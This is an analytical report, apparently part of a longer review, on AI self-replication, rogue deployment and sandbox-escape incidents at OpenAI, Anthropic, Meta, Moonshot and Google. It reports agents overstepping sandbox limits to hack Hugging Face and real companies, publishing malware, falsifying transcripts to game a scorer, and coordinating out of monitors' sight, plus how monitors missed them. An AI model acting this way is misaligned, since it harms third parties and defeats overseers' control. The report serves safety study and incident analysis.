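In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help. One success does not show how reliable the process is. If each step succeeded one time in three, as the model's attempts did in the main experiment, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps.

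The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had suitable chips, enough disk space, one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have such chips, and that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck. They did not test whether a model could find such servers.

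Their reply is that capable models are getting smaller and machines that can run them are becoming more common. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. This reply works well for small open models, but less so for a leading commercial model, which would have to find dozens of chips with fast connections between them. A leading model could build a smaller version of itself or hand its plans to an open model, as the Claude and GPT agents in effect did when they installed Qwen, but the model that survived outside would then be less capable than the one that escaped.

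Paying for computing could also expose an escaped AI. Cloud companies check customers' identities and can close accounts, banks keep records, and many cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly. An AI could avoid paying by using hijacked machines, or it could have a person rent computers on its behalf. It may also have moved by the time investigators trace a payment. Still, an AI spending thousands of dollars a day would need a steady income and a way to hide it, and RepliBench's simplified purchases do not test whether a model could maintain both for months.

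### Staying in operation

An escaped AI has to keep running after its developer, the police and the owners of the computers it is using start looking for it. Researchers have the least evidence about this stage because few experiments include anyone trying to remove the AI.

Sceptics argue that an AI spreading copies of itself would be easy to detect because its weights are enormous files, its chips run hot and cost money, and its search for new targets produces unusual network traffic. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI produce much of the same activity every day, and that their agents' copies differed enough that no single fixed description would catch them all. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

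The Alibaba case supports both sides. The firewall detected the agent's traffic, and any company would probably notice a sudden loss of expensive computing power. But the developers at first mistook the agent for an ordinary intruder. A company that found an AI on its machines might make the same mistake, and might clean one server without warning anyone that the AI could be on others.

Many copies of an AI can succeed together even if each one is unreliable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-copying AI program released into an isolated network of varied machines. Individual attempts to break in often failed, but the program continued to spread because other copies kept trying the difficult targets.

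Whether such a population grows depends on how many new copies the average copy makes before defenders remove it. Suppose a copy manages to install itself on one in three of the suitable machines it finds. If it finds six before it is removed, it leaves two successors on average, and after three generations one copy has become eight. If it finds only two, it leaves two-thirds of a successor on average, and the population eventually dies out. Defenders therefore don't have to catch every copy quickly to stop the spread. But eliminating the last few copies may be much harder than stopping growth, particularly if some of them stay inactive.

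The supply of suitable machines matters more here than how fast an AI can copy itself. A small model that needs only one chip might be able to run unnoticed on thousands of machines, but a leading model that needs 25 chips would have far fewer options, and the owners of those chips would have more reason to check what was using them.

### Operating inside the developer's systems

An AI could avoid several of these stages by staying inside the developer's own systems. A rogue deployment there would not require copying the weights, because the developer's machines already have them loaded. Anthropic treats self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue internal deployment as separate risks in its report on Mythos Preview, and the two have quite different requirements.

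| Stage | Copying itself out | Running unauthorised inside |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox | Necessary | Necessary unless the agent may already start other agents |
| Reaching the internet | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Gaining credentials | To reach the weights and move them out | To start programs and use chips |
| Obtaining the weights | Must copy terabytes unnoticed | Can use the developer's running models |
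| Computers and money | Must find and pay for them, or steal them | Uses the developer's |
| Staying in operation | Against many parties, none of whom controls every machine | Against one company that controls them all |

Starting an internal deployment could be simple. A company may run thousands of agents at once, some with permission to start others. One of these might start another agent under a plausible name, with instructions nobody had approved. Agents already have considerable power over shared systems. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one test, it stopped every user's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful.

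An agent could also copy itself just to complete an ordinary task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. One obvious way to do this is to start more copies. Air and colleagues cite a similar 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under such pressure. The agents already controlled the computers, so they did not have to break through any barrier.

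For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the capabilities and alignment of AI models at four companies, and the monitoring around them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR could therefore consider whether an agent could start a rogue deployment with the permissions it had and the oversight it faced, which a test in an artificial sandbox cannot do.

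METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not make one highly robust. This is a judgement about what was possible, so it is weaker evidence than an observed case would be. It is stronger evidence than results from a test with planted flaws, because METR was assessing the systems that the companies used. The RepliBench results fit this conclusion, since models there also did better at the early steps than at staying in place.

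The models had some surprising weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that they often tried to hide secrets from the AI systems monitoring them by writing in a common encoding that those systems could read just as easily. This is a bad mistake for an AI that has to stay hidden for weeks, but it is the kind a better model would stop making.

The developer's main advantage is that it owns everything the rogue agent depends on, so staff would not have to find copies on other people's computers. Once they know about the agent, they can revoke credentials, stop every program on the affected machines or turn the machines off. Doing this thoroughly could interrupt the company's research and its service to customers, so managers might hesitate if they had only a vague suspicion.

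One kind of escape can also lead to the other. An agent running unnoticed inside the company would have time to look for credentials and send the weights out slowly, so an upload limit that would defeat a two-day theft might not stop one lasting most of a year. Greenblatt also pointed out that an intruder could use the developer's machines to run the model without monitoring. He considered this much less bad than losing the weights, but thought it could still cause huge problems. A limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent it, since the weights would not have to leave the company.

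## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day.

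The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

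Many of the tasks could not be solved honestly. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from OpenAI's internal package store, Artifactory, which could download from the internet. The freight company's package server in the earlier example had the same weakness.

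### From the first notes to the restart

The incident began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the files, failed, and left a file of its own in the store. On 12 May another agent lacked a protein database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

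By 26 May, partly through tips on the message board, agents had found a flaw that made the store pass their requests on to the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the people who led the response to the July outage did not realize the board existed or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

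The agents' traffic caused the store to fail late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they knew about and brought up a rebuilt store on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### The intrusion

The earliest run in the investigators' records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July. That day, agents also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. The board that most of them came to use began with an agent asking for ideas because it was stuck on an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on it.

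On 9 July agents took over a test system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

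At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their credentials had stopped working and simply waited.

On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion run by autonomous AI agents. The company did not yet know which model the agents used. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead used a freely available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Because safeguards against hacking can slow down the people responding to it, other potential victims may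 need to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's agents were still active and had turned back to the company's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and a security alert led staff to stop the tests. While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies finding the credentials as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests for similar cases.

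OpenAI took about 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face had ended the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

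Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out from published information how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, so they had no need to attack anyone. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that an AI would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had never implemented that second check. The agents spent days trying to defeat it, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

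The agents also learned to falsify their own records to fool the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7% of those they evaluated. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed the word "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they found were small tests like this one, and the agents always said they were tampering to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors rely on different records. Either way, the agents found a way to make a record show one command while the system ran another, and a monitor that relies on such records could miss a real attack.

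In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had wanted to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the scorer as a motive. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Guarding the answers better would not have removed the main motive, because the agents already had the flags.

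The case also shows that premise 2 of the argument should require only that an agent believes it would gain from being unconfined. These agents gained nothing by leaving the sandbox and would have scored better by submitting their flags at once. Someone at OpenAI who had checked what the scorer rewarded would have found no reason for an agent to leave.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

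Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their records date from 7 July or later. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier training or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost everything known about the human decisions, including the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

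The records were probably close to complete by the end of the investigation. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders and found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI then provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

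A more serious weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described one agent's disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying deliberately, but they thought they might not have noticed if it had.

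These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count comes mostly from matching patterns in text and is fairly reliable. The breakdown of motives depends on an AI's judgement, which the investigators had no time to check in detail, so the 60 and 30 figures are rough. The evidence that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer is much stronger, since they discussed it constantly on the board and built large joint projects around it.

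### The routes involved

Most links in the chain fit one of the four routes, though a few mix two.

| Date | Link in the chain | Route |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI unintentionally sets impossible training tasks | Human error |
| May | OpenAI gives agents a shared login to a store that can reach the internet | Over-delegation |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | Technical escape |
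| Late May | A team sees this, but the warning does not reach the people who later need it | Human error |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the store | Technical escape |
| 27 June | On-call staff let the run continue | Human error |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning | Human error and over-delegation |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new flaws and reach the internet again | Technical escape |
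| 10 July | Agents find logins that Hugging Face users had exposed | Human error, outside OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Technical escape |
| 19 July | Agents take over an OpenAI cluster, using a publicly known flaw | Technical escape, helped by human error |

Several of the technical escapes used previously unknown flaws, so keeping software up to date would not have been enough to prevent them. They took more skill than the escapes in the container tests of spring 2026, where models used planted weaknesses. But each technical escape succeeded against a system that people already had some reason to distrust or were not watching closely.

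Over-delegation is the least clear of the three. OpenAI let tens of thousands of agents run, some for days, without the monitoring of models' reasoning that it used for most of its internal coding agents. That was more freedom than anyone could supervise. But nobody had decided that the agents were trustworthy. Staff were relying on the sandbox, which they wrongly thought was secure, so their mistake was about the sandbox rather than the AI.

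### Decisions that could have ended it

The best opportunity to intervene was probably in late May, because the research model was still being trained. Some of its cheating in training earned rewards, which made it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication both increased over a training run that contributed to the model. Wiping the board in July deleted the agents' messages but did not change the model, which had by then learned to look for such channels. Pausing training in May might have prevented both this behaviour and the breach. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

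Stopping the run on 27 June would have achieved less by itself. It would have limited what the agents could do, since they had been administrators for less than a day, but the flaws would have remained for agents in the next run to find. Stopping the run would have helped mainly if someone had then asked why agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages.

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July led most directly to the attack. Staff had just learned that the tests had led to an administrator-level compromise, and they fixed the known flaw and resumed within two days. That is a normal response to a software fault, but it was inadequate here because the agents would keep searching for other flaws. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI developed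 that monitoring further after the incident and tuned its retrospective checks to this kind of behaviour. Still, the agents discussed their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

Changing the instructions might also have helped. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied equally to every agent, about seven would have attacked instead of 700. But even a few agents could still have started an attack, because a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and shared them with the rest.

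OpenAI could also have given agents an acceptable way to stop by rewarding them for reporting that a task looked impossible, as it now plans to do in training. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI could not have deleted them all, because a test needs some tasks that current models cannot do to measure progress.

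The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

### What the incident does not show

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any agent copied model weights. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so stopping those machines would have stopped the agents. These accounts offer limited reassurance because the independent investigation did not cover 19 July, when the agents had their widest access to OpenAI's systems.

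Recovery was still slow, even though OpenAI controlled the machines. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed the key material they left in the package store, and on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found it and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI also needed more than a week to find every copy in use. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

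There is also no sign that the agents wanted freedom or survival for its own sake. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which an agent trying to preserve itself would be unlikely to do. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". But many agents did work for what they called the "collective", sharing discoveries that could not help their own scores. The AI classifier labeled 66 of the 100 agents it examined as having a general interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The group mostly wanted to cheat on a test, which is a narrow goal, but credentials and infrastructure would be useful for almost any goal.

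No agent appears to have escaped by persuading someone at OpenAI to let it out. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied, although both were working from a system the group had hacked. However, some agents requested access to restricted datasets through Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. One agent chose a particular stolen login for its request because the account looked more established. Wijk and colleagues do not say who or what approved the successful requests, so deception may have played a small part in gaining access to datasets, though not in getting past the barriers around the agents themselves.

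The agents persuaded one another. One agent paused because it thought the attack might be unauthorised, then resumed when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. This gives operators little reason to expect that some agents will report the others. Operators who use one AI to approve another's requests also have to consider that the approving AI could be persuaded.

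### Loss of control or failed test security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack, and argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

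The other reading is that a company ran dangerous tests without adequate security. Sam Altman's first statement, quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), described what happened as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". OpenAI's technical report describes a rare combination of circumstances that its public products do not share. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who was suspicious of the more dramatic version, called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that sells AI has some interest in making its models sound formidable. But Hutchins was criticising how OpenAI presented the attack, and Hugging Face had detected and described it before OpenAI said anything.

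Treating the incident as a security problem explains why it lasted so long. Staff had several chances to stop it with ordinary decisions, and the attack on Hugging Face ended once the company cut off access. The incident therefore does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, and it would rank as a deviation on the scale used by Stix and colleagues unless the full cost turns out to be enormous. OpenAI describes loss of control only as a possibility that the incident revealed.

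But poor security does not explain why the agents attacked. They often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. With a well-aligned model, the same poor security would have led to some failed tasks rather than a coordinated break-in at another company. Premise 1 was therefore true of these agents in a limited but practical sense, and premise 3 was true of the barriers OpenAI had built. Premise 4 did not hold, mainly because the agents still depended on computers and credentials that people could take away.

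## Human error: how safeguards fail without being defeated

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find flaws in OpenAI's barriers, although staff made this easier by missing or misreading early alerts. A barrier can also fail when nothing attacks it, because someone configured it wrongly, misunderstood what it did, or ignored a sign that it was open. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests it believed were cut off from the internet.

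### Why several safeguards can fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He was thinking of systems like nuclear power stations, where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and one failure can set off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

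The psychologist James Reason was more hopeful about adding defences. In his model, from the 1990s, each defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day, and others from decisions made long before, such as the freight company's network changes in March and May.

Adding safeguards helps most if they fail independently. Suppose a company has four checks for unwanted internet connections, and each check misses one connection in ten. If the checks fail independently, all four will miss only one in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same contractor's assurance that the network is closed, they will tend to fail together, and the company is little better off than with one check.

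### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, which, like ExploitGym, require a model to break in and retrieve a flag. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models connected to the internet without either company knowing.

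After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. The first two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

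Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user at a fictional company. After failing against its assigned target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, and although it recognised each time that the system was real, it never stopped for that reason. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling employees of its fictional target to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish malware under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Publishing the package took more than a thousand further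 actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the malware within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as someone had configured it to. The model looked elsewhere, ran experiments to see whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica of it. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

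In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its access to the target by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It realised that the task was impossible and tried to quit, but a configuration error in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

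These events fit Reason's account better than Perrow's. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people would have had time to step in if they had been watching. Nobody had confirmed that the connection was closed, and the instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Like OpenAI and AISI, Anthropic had switched off the filters against hacking. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

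The instructions may have made things worse, because telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to dismiss evidence that it does. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give an order instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left the connection open.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and it was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. By 31 August it blamed the models' reasoning as well as its own security. On 9 September it concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it called biased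 reasoning. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

One of several experiments that led to this change tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from its run, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, or about 1%. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so much less often when trying to finish the task.

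The researchers also restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malware, and edited what it saw. When they gave it stronger signs that the network was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in either case. The July explanation doesn't account for this, because a model that attacked only because it thought its targets were fake should have attacked less often when it suspected they were real. AISI later got similar results when it simulated a different attack by Mythos 5.

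Explicit statements did have some effect on the model, however. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the malware by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which targets were permitted stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

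Replays also undermined the most encouraging finding from July. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its restraint in the actual incident may have been largely luck.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It correctly identified its target as real but mistakenly treated its access as authorised. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. It touched the target's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice on the system that prohibited access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero.

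Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal activity. They gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but such tools can produce false explanations, and the case for biased reasoning does not depend on them. AI graders classified most of the answers in the behavioural experiments, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Still, Anthropic's first explanation largely excused its product and its later one did not, so self-serving bias is an unlikely reason for the change.

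Outside confirmation is more limited. In September Anthropic said METR would investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but these addressed other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

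### Testing other models in the same situation

Anthropic then built simulated exercises to see how often its models would repeat the behaviour. In one, a model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malware, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Other tests used ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary.

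| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better in the hacking exercise than their predecessor Mythos 5, at about 30% compared with about 80%. But they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks unusually bad in this test. The sandbox results are better evidence of progress, since the two newest models had the lowest rates there.

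The percentages probably overstate how often models would do such things in a real test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so a model that is always careful when it believes a target is real could still score badly. But the incidents showed that models can be wrong for many hours about whether a target is real, so their willingness to cause harm in what they take to be a simulation is still a risk.

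### Are human error and misalignment rival explanations?

If the two explanations were rivals, evidence for one would count against the other. Anthropic's replays allow a rough test of this, because a replay can use a different model with the same human mistakes, or the same model with a mistake corrected.

Changing the model made a large difference, but newer models were not always better. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its malware plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 held back every time. At the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 hardly ever held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

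Correcting the human mistakes also made a large difference. When the research model had a command for abandoning a broken task, and permission to use it without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone once its instructions forbade access. The open connection let the models reach the internet, and their recklessness and biased reasoning help explain what they did there.

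Human decisions also contributed to the misalignment. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it, and another version without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it after the company's tests showed only a slight decline in alignment. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

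Flawed training tasks may also have contributed. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about such environments as false alarms. To test the effects of this kind of training, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. Anthropic has not shown that flawed tasks caused the Mythos 5 incident, and it found no single root cause.

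Misalignment can weaken a safeguard people have built. Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. A company that treats such an incident purely as human error might close the connection and release the model unchanged, while one that blames only the model might retrain it without checking the next contractor's network.

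### Similar cases at Meta, Moonshot and Google

Meta also had an incident involving Irregular's test environment. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about containment and the decision to test with reduced safeguards. Both questions are fair, because a developer that hires a contractor still decides which safeguards to switch off.

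Frontier Security, an American startup, disclosed a milder case involving Kimi K3, a model it was testing from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the model probed its network, found that it could still reach GitHub although most other sites were blocked, and downloaded the test's answers. It did not attack anyone. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the configuration was to blame. As with Anthropic, both can be to blame, since the configuration made GitHub available and the model copied the answers instead of solving the problem.

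Google's model got into protected systems in three cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time once it determined that the target company was real. Google had known about the cases since July but did not think they warranted disclosure, and it confirmed them only when the newspaper asked in September.

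The number of published incidents is therefore a minimum, and it depends on who has looked for incidents and who is willing to report them. But METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Escapes from biological laboratories

Biologists have practised containment for much longer, and their record shows how trained people fail at it. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and of 16 accidental escapes. These numbers are minimums, because no worldwide system requires laboratories to report their accidents.

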